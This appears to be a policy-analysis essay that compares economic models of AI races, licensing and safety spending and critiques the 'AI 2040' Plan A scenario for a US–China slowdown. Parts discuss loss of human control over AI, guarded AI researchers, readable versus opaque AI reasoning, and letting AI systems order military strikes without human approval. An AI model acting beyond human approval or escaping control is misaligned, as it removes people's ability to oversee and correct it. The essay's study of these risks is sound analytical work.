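Winning beats losing by 7 in this example, and would still do so if a catastrophe cost 5,000 instead of 50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the first to build AGI takes everything. The shared catastrophe cancels out of that model's conditions for when the rivals act. The result in the example depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. A company that put the risk at 40% if it won and 10% if its rival did would expect −14 from winning and −5 from losing, so it would prefer to lose. A company convinced that it was the most careful would have even more reason to race.

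The effect of limiting resources such as computing power depends on the number of competitors. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether it also raises or lowers the risk when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical number. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers have enough for safety work as well as speed.

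However, lowering the risk at arrival does not necessarily lower the risk by 2060. Suppose extra resources cut the risk of catastrophe at arrival from 20% to 15% but raise the chance that AGI arrives by 2060 from 50% to 80%. The risk of a catastrophe from AGI by 2060 then rises from 10% to 12%. An analyst applying the model to the licensing example would have to include both effects.

Licensing could reduce the risk in this model even if inspectors never find a fault, because the cost of applying drives some competitors out. The baseline would matter here too, since a patchwork of state laws might also drive out small companies, while pre-emption with no rules might let more in.

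An earlier paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), models a government that sets the price of computing power. In the model, cheaper computing makes systems less safe if the effort needed to make them safe rises enough as they become more capable. The government can also subsidise a single developer enough for that developer to win the race and still afford a high level of safety. Whether cheap computing is dangerous therefore depends partly on how hard it is to make better systems safe, a technical fact that an economic model has to assume.

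### Rivals who can watch each other

The risk of a shared catastrophe can also make rivals more cautious. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees how capable the other has become. The main model has no government, and the paper examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down by themselves. The model is therefore mainly useful for describing the baseline in which voluntary commitments continue.

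Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster becomes possible only once the leader goes above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

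The companies can "race", which means always developing at full speed, or "pace", which means staying level with the safety threshold once they have reached it together. If the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ, there are two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Racing together instead of pacing makes both companies' profits grow faster by the first amount. If λ is smaller than that, the extra growth is worth the danger, and permanent pacing can't be sustained. A company whose rival will always race compares λ with the larger second amount, because slowing down reduces its own growth without slowing the rival. If λ is above the second amount, the company gains by slowing down briefly even against such a rival, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

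The next table uses α = 2 and β = 1, values from the paper's illustrations, and a hazard rate of 0.3. The units are arbitrary.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium when λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because companies that keep level with the threshold give up less growth. In the middle row, the companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. This makes the effect of licensing hard to estimate. If the companies would have paced anyway, licensing adds little, but if they would have raced, a law that moved them to the other equilibrium could remove most of the danger.

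Greater danger also favours pacing, so a measure that reduces the danger can lead companies to race. If new emergency measures reduced λ from 0.3 to 0.09 in the last row, the hazard would fall below the lower cutoff, and companies that would have stayed at the threshold and faced no risk would race above it instead. A safety measure that makes the threshold rise faster doesn't have this effect. An analyst using the model would therefore have to distinguish work that makes a disaster less likely at a given level of capability from work that raises the level companies can safely reach.

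Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their newest systems for a fixed time before releasing them. A company that breaks its promise can build up a lead before its rival notices. With g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible with delays of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Pacing is possible in more cases if internal progress is revealed earlier, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. A licensing regime's inspectors could also reveal progress earlier, even if the regulator never refused an application.

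The model assumes that the safety threshold keeps rising during a pause, which would be false if safety research depended on ever more advanced systems. A third company that ignored the other two could also undermine the result. On the other hand, the companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

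They classify the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as one where companies make their decisions once and for all. This probably explains much of the difference between the two models. The fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain a company that expects its rival to notice and respond, but it does little if the company has to commit before seeing what the rival does. Which model is closer to reality therefore depends partly on how soon AI companies learn what their competitors have built.

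### Users who can switch to something else

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) focuses on how the organisations and people who use AI choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it can't. Export restrictions, licensing requirements and controls on computing hardware change the relative costs of these channels. The formal model compares users' choices before and after such a change to find when the policy steers users as intended, when it does little and when it makes uncontrolled proliferation worse.

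For example, suppose 100 organisations use a monitored service and 10 run an unmonitored model on their own computers. Licensing halves the danger from each monitored user but makes the service more expensive, so 15 organisations stop using AI and 5 switch to unmonitored models. (All these numbers are invented.) If an unmonitored user is k times as dangerous as a monitored one was before licensing, the total danger changes from

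100 + 10k to 40 + 15k

Licensing reduces the total only if k is below 12. If nobody switched, it would do so for any value of k.

This resembles development moving abroad in the earlier licensing model, except that a user can switch without leaving the country. The result could reverse if the government also made the monitored service cheaper or unmonitored models harder to obtain. A regime that only adds costs to the monitored service is the most likely to backfire. The size of the effect depends on how readily users switch, which researchers could start to measure soon after a price or rule changes.

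### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his model, a single decision-maker controls the launch date. Waiting lowers the risk that AI kills everyone, but more people die of old age and disease before AI can help them. The baseline is therefore a world where people keep dying at today's rate.

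People now have about 40 years left to live on average, which Bostrom represents as an annual death rate m₀ of 1/40. He assumes that a successful launch would lower it to m₁ = 1/1,400, roughly the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety research reduce this risk at a continuous rate k. The expected number of remaining years of life, if the launch happens after t years, is

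E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first term covers the years that people live while waiting. The second is the probability of surviving the wait, times the probability that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/k) · ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

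As an example, suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Then k = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and

t* = (1/0.105) · ln[0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243] ≈ 9.4 years

By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Roughly a fifth of the population has died of other causes, but expected remaining life is still about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

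The next table gives the result of the formula for other values.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
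| **Risk at which waiting stops** | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

A higher initial risk always makes the best wait longer or leaves it at zero. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The last row is the same for every initial risk, because it equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). At that point, another year of research would save fewer years of life than people would lose by waiting.

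The best wait in the example depends mostly on the enormous gain in life expectancy. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years on average instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 19.5 years instead of 9.4. A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence could also lengthen the best wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's models, caring less about the distant future makes it best to wait longer before launch, unless life after a successful launch would be so much better that people are impatient to reach it. In his most detailed models, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, launching after good results and waiting after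 bad ones is better than setting a fixed date.

The largest omission from Bostrom's calculation is deliberate: it covers only people who already exist and gives no weight to the generations who would never live if everyone died. He cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be best when those generations count. But counting them need not mean waiting until AGI is almost certainly safe. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

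Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The formula would then treat the certain death of half of humanity as no worse than a 50% chance that everyone dies, which is a problem because many people would never accept a plan that was sure to kill billions so that others could live longer. He does discuss how the best launch date differs between people, and argues that those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

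### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the development of AI as given. He models a representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. He compares this with spending nothing to reduce the risk. Like Bostrom in his main model, Jones initially gives no weight to future generations.

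American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. To avoid a 1% risk of death, the average person should therefore be willing to pay $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

where x is the amount spent, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and a measures how well the money works. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

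The recommended spending changes a lot with the assumptions. It is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large and 23.2% if it is twice as large. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and is 29.5% if modest weight is given to future people, equal in number to those alive now.

Jones also gives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

ξ · T · W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. In the main case, W is 0.6 and the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective (ξ = 0.1), the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The answer therefore depends heavily on ξ, which nobody has measured for AI and for which there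 is little evidence.

To deal with this uncertainty, Jones draws ten million sets of parameters at random. The initial risk, for example, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2%, and φ anywhere from 0 to 1. He then finds the best level of spending for each set. The average is 8.1% of GDP, though in 33.1% of the draws the best level is zero. Raising the upper limit for the initial risk from 2% to 10% increases the average to 20.7%.

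The 8.1% is an average of the policies that would each be best if the government knew the true parameters. A government has to choose one policy before it knows them, and the best choice can be quite different from that average. Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and the other parameters are as in the main case. The best levels of spending are 0 and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But expected welfare depends only on the average risk, which is 1%, so a government that doesn't know which case it is in should spend 15.8%.

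A rough calculation with Jones's distributions, keeping the period fixed at ten years, suggests that the best single level of spending is about 12% of GDP. That would strengthen his conclusion that large spending can be justified, but the conclusion would still depend just as much on the distributions, which he chose to cover a wide range rather than because data supported them.

Under Bostrom's formula, launching immediately can be the best choice at a risk of 5%, while Jones would spend a large part of GDP to reduce a risk of 1%. These results are compatible because the models reduce risk in different ways. In Bostrom's model, the only way is to wait, while about 2.5% of people die each year, whereas in Jones's, people reduce the risk by consuming less, without waiting. A government could follow both by spending heavily on safety without delaying AI. Neither paper includes competing companies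 or a regulator, so we can't use either to estimate what licensing would add.

### A mechanism, a sign or a magnitude

Laufer and colleagues identify a mechanism by which a weak safety rule can backfire, and the conditions under which it does. Their proof refutes the claim that a weak rule is always better than none, but it doesn't show that any particular state law has backfired. They call their model stylized because it represents every kind of safety concern by one number. To apply it, researchers would have to find out whether companies already exceed the legal minimum, and whether developers cut their own safety work after a rule for their customers takes effect.

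The race models also give the direction of an effect, but only on one side of a cutoff. Nobody knows what α, β and λ are for real companies, or the critical number of AI companies in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who themselves say that policies can improve welfare in "some environments". Several of these models assume that being first brings an enormous reward, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, as with related climate models.

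Only Bostrom and Jones offer magnitudes, and both are careful about them. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Jones says his question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. A comparison with spending during the COVID-19 pandemic helped him approach it, but he says the comparison has many limitations.

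None of these models can produce a figure like the −3.5 points in the invented example, because they don't include elections, repeal or a later regime adopted after an incident, and most don't represent calendar dates such as 2060. Someone building a larger model could still use them to identify four behaviors it must include, all of which the earlier crude, two-parameter model of licensing left out: developers who take less care when their customers face rules, competitors who leave the market, users who switch to unmonitored systems, and rivals who slow down only if they can see each other.

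## Detailed scenarios as comparisons between AI governance plans

A written scenario can include the elections, broken promises and dates that formal models leave out, though it usually follows only one course of events. The most detailed example about AI governance is *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

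The scenario has a 90-page PDF version and more than a dozen supplements. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) notes that the group was still making corrections in late September, so some figures differ between versions.

### From a race to an agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a step-by-step account. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author. The starting point is a world where companies are about to automate AI research. AI systems could then design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, a process known as an intelligence explosion. In the assumed alternative, nobody controls this process, and it ends in either extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Plan A departs from that course in five steps:

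1. After several alarming incidents, an American president proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
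4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work under guard on how to make more powerful AI safe.
5. Around 2040, once the safety problem seems solved, the two countries allow superintelligence.

Under the scenario's assumptions, America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The comparison is therefore between the best version of the regime and a very bad version of the world without it. A separate supplement lists the assumptions, so critics can change one and work out what follows.

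The scenario also has shorter branches for other strategies, including Plan S, a much longer shutdown of AI development. In a discussion of the scenario, AI Futures Project said that these branches contain less detail and stop without a definite outcome. Readers can compare Plan A with a race in some depth, but much less well with its closest alternatives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, has put rough numbers on the main comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, and thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. Together, these estimates imply that Plan A lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points, ten times the effect of licensing in the invented example. Both estimates are his judgements, and no model in the scenario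 produces them.

### Why the delay ends in 2040

Alexander gives several reasons why the two countries don't wait much longer, even if slowing down is very valuable. Arms agreements break down. For example, the nuclear deal that the United States and other countries reached with Iran lasted barely two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous system. A long delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that advanced AI might help prevent.

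The remaining reason is the estimate of how quickly a secret project could advance. The authors estimate that the two countries could account for 98.5% of existing chips. They assume the worst about the other 1.5%, which is that a government has hidden them and is using them to build military AI. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This figure largely determines the timetable, because the open projects have to finish their safety work before a hidden one can overtake them.

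The figure would be too high if someone found a method that needed far less computing power. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that such discoveries have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but Plan A would create billions of expert-level AI researchers and publish the methods that companies discover, making them available to a secret project. A decade under those conditions might produce more such discoveries than earlier decades did.

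In the economic model, the delay seems to sacrifice little because world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live well on a citizens' dividend. Alexander can therefore promise a cure for cancer by 2035 in the slow world. At 3% growth a year, output would rise by only about a third over the decade. If AI is much less productive than the authors expect, the benefits under Plan A will be far smaller, but the danger that justifies the plan will probably be far smaller too.

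### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project argued for this approach before publishing Plan A. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is doing what best serves its interests. Researchers also use race models to study that second question with equations.

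According to the group, many proposals fail this test. Someone who calls for "democratic" AI development may have no idea what that would involve. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do in the year before China caught up. In a detailed scenario, retraining programmes stop making sense once AI can also do the jobs people are retraining for.

The method also changed Plan A. In an early draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before they had the technology to check on each other. The authors added a crash programme to develop it and concluded that governments should start such work now.

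The group's assessment of legal liability depends heavily on the world it chose. Its story is set in 2027, when an American company suspects that its best system is unsafe but has only a two-month lead over a Chinese rival. A law that makes the company pay for damage does little to help it decide what to do. The group accepts that liability could matter more if the main danger is people misusing AI, because courts would still exist to award damages. It advises supporters of modest policies to find a story in which their policy matters, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to contrive events to reach it. Writing the story doesn't solve the problem of how much weight to give each version.

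Passing the test is also weak evidence, as the group says, because an imaginative writer could invent a world in which almost any policy helps. Licensing, for example, would pass in a story where an inspector finds a dangerous model in time but fail in one where developers move abroad.

To make a comparison, the writer should examine the world without the policy as closely as the world with it. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement thought the authors hadn't done this. He argued that a president might simply take over the AI companies if voters come to fear AI and resent the companies that build it, and that the scenario omits this possibility. The alternative to Plan A would then be a government project, with quite different risks from a race between private firms. Another reader objected that governments often don't follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs.

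### The odds against one detailed story

A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 33%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a less detailed one that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension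 easier to imagine.

*AI 2040* gives reasons of this kind for 90 pages. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario can make its author overestimate how likely it is. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

Whether a low probability counts against a recommendation depends on who is deciding. A president deciding whether to propose the agreement can ignore how likely presidents are to propose such agreements. But the chances that China accepts, that the inspections work and that the agreement lasts all matter, because they are outside American control.

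The value of a campaign depends on how much it raises a plan's chance of adoption and how much the plan would lower the risk. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to 6%. If Plan A lowers the risk by 35 points, the campaign reduces the expected risk by 0.35 points. If the same effort could raise the chance of licensing by 20 percentage points, and licensing lowers the risk by 3.5 points as in the invented example, the reduction would be 0.7 points. Kokotajlo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that it is still good to recommend the best policy to people who probably won't listen. This is a fair reason to publish the plan, since someone may want it in a crisis, but not to spend every campaigner's time on it.

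Critics can overstate how improbable a plan is by pointing to the details of its scenario. The Plan A scenario puts America's data centres in Mongolia, but many other sites would do. An analyst should add up the probability of all the histories in which an agreement like this works. Uneven detail is probably the more serious distortion. A reader who has followed Plan A year by year will find it easier to believe than Plan S, which is only sketched.

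### Dry tinder

Plan A restrains software progress but lets the stock of chips grow. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the agreement breaks down, developers will have far more computing power for an intelligence explosion than they would have had without it.

Davidson takes his figures from the authors' own supplement. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After k tenfold increases, the speed-up is

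5^k

which is 25 in 2033 (k = 2) and about 600 in 2040 (k = 4). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

A comment on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the last figure, because some steps, such as waiting a week for the result of an experiment, take the same time however many chips are available. If such waiting makes up 5% of the year, the speed-up in 2040 is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/625), or about 19 instead of 625. The explosion then takes nearly three weeks, which is still very little time for governments to notice and respond.

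The authors know about the problem, which Davidson raised when he read a draft. To address it, they propose making the build-up reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

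Davidson doubts that this would work. A government might take days to detect cheating, and the cheater might have copied its best systems elsewhere by then. He is most worried that the victim would choose not to strike. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would protect the cheater here, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its computing power would drop from about half of America's to about a tenth if both sides had to rely on chips stored from before the agreement.

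To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry, and the two countries would have to rely on these systems to prevent the building of AI they didn't trust.

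### Freezing the chips instead

Davidson leans towards the reverse plan, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. His best argument is that a government that starts by limiting chips can build more if it needs them, whereas one that starts by building them and finds that it can't control them has to demolish data centres on which much of the economy depends. He accepts that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He also accepts that Plan A's approach probably produces safer AI, because large systems can reason in readable text, while more efficient ones might reason in a form that people can't follow. He isn't sure which plan is better, and he thinks the authors aren't either.

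A participant in AI Futures Project's discussion favoured a similar policy he called Plan A*, and thought that heavy limits on chips might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Someone replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans competitive with Plan A.

Others would go further, with a form of Plan S that dismantles the entire chip supply chain. This would remove the computing capacity that could fuel rapid AI progress and make it hard for a secret project to replace worn-out chips. But a small hidden stock of chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage in a world without other advanced AI than in one where every major country has it. The authors told supporters of Plan S that it is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

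Some critics also want to stop researchers from publishing their methods, whereas Plan A requires companies to make their research public. According to one reply in the discussion, if research were secret but jointly supervised by the American and Chinese governments, both would learn of any very efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it without the other finding out. The agreement would then survive only if each government was too afraid of the technology to use it, even while suspecting that its rival might.

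These disputes are mostly about which agreement is best, so the parties can settle them without estimating the danger of an uncontrolled race. But they do need to estimate how likely each agreement is to break down and what would happen if it did.

### Two other designs

A separate proposal for an international agreement to forestall superintelligence, presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), weighs the agreement's drawbacks against those of continued racing. This comparison makes sense if racing is what would otherwise happen, but it makes almost any agreement look good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected loss is 50 from racing, 15 from a halt and 12 from a slowdown. The halt reduces the expected loss by 35 compared with racing, but a government that could get either agreement would face an expected loss 3 higher if it chose the halt.

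The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* rather than choosing one alternative. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or many compete. Each has two possible endings.

The scenarios come from morphological analysis, in which researchers list the uncertain features of the future, give each several possible values, discard combinations whose values contradict each other, and choose a few contrasting ones from the rest. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 features. Even with only two values for each, that would allow about 34 million combinations, so the final five scenarios depend heavily on judgement. Two main features with two values each give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination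 and differ in some other way.

This approach makes it harder to hide an assumption about what happens without a policy. A legislator could ask what licensing would do in each of the five worlds and might find that it helps when many companies compete but entrenches a dominant one. But the scenarios have no probabilities, so the legislator couldn't turn the answers into an expected effect. The think tank doesn't offer the scenarios as predictions, and it recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

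*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), offers five scenarios that leave out any policy intervention by the UK government. Using these scenarios as a baseline can overstate a new policy's effect, as can using climate scenarios that assume no climate policy.

### When the alternative is less dangerous

Davidson's objection shows that the case for Plan A depends heavily on what would happen without it. If extinction is almost certain without the plan, a faster intelligence explosion can't make matters much worse. But if computing power would otherwise have been too scarce for an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the agreement could create a new danger.

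To put this in symbols, let b be the probability that the agreement breaks down, r_H the risk of catastrophe if it holds, r_B the risk after a breakdown and r₀ the risk if nobody signs it. The agreement lowers the risk as long as

b < (r₀ − r_H) / (r_B − r_H)

The table uses invented values of 5% for r_H and 90% for r_B. With a 12% chance of a breakdown, the overall risk under the agreement is about 15%, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A.

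| What happens without the agreement | Risk without it (invented) | Effect if b is 12% | Agreement stops helping when b reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous race | 80% | −65 points | 88% |
| Dangerous race | 50% | −35 points | 53% |
| Race that a later agreement interrupts | 20% | −5 points | 18% |
| Slow progress with no intelligence explosion | 10% | +5 points | 6% |

The chance of a breakdown may be higher than 12%. If the agreement had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. At that failure rate, the agreement would still lower the risk in the first two rows, but it would raise the risk in the other two.

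The last row needs caution because slower AI progress would probably make the world safer with the agreement too. But even if a lasting agreement removed all the risk, the threshold would rise only to 11%. The table also omits a drawback of the agreement. Alexander writes that if AI produces only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten replied that it would matter, because governments would have delayed those inventions for nothing.

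In the third row, the alternative is less dangerous because the incidents that persuade the president in Plan A could also persuade a later president. How much this matters depends on when superintelligence would arrive. If it would arrive in 2030, as the authors assume, an agreement in 2032 would come too late to help. If it would arrive in 2036, the choice might be between signing in 2029 and signing in 2032. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules, so even his preferred route involves some delay.

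Signing an agreement early means that inspectors have fewer chips to find and a cheater has less capable AI to use against them. Waiting gives engineers time to finish the monitoring equipment, which Alexander says would take one or two years. If the later agreement were safer, signing early would raise the risk, just as licensing does in the invented example when a strict later regime is likely enough.

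The choice of alternative also affects smaller disputes about Plan A. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two countries, such as whether a new training method is too dangerous to allow. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement, with open research and the threat of destruction, would be a significant improvement on the present situation. This is a reason to prefer Plan A to no agreement, but a weaker reason to adopt it if a few more years of negotiation would produce a treaty with proper rules.

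Work on monitoring is worthwhile under most of these assumptions. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The work would also make a good later agreement more likely. That would lower the risk in the world without an early agreement, and so reduce the estimated benefit of signing early.
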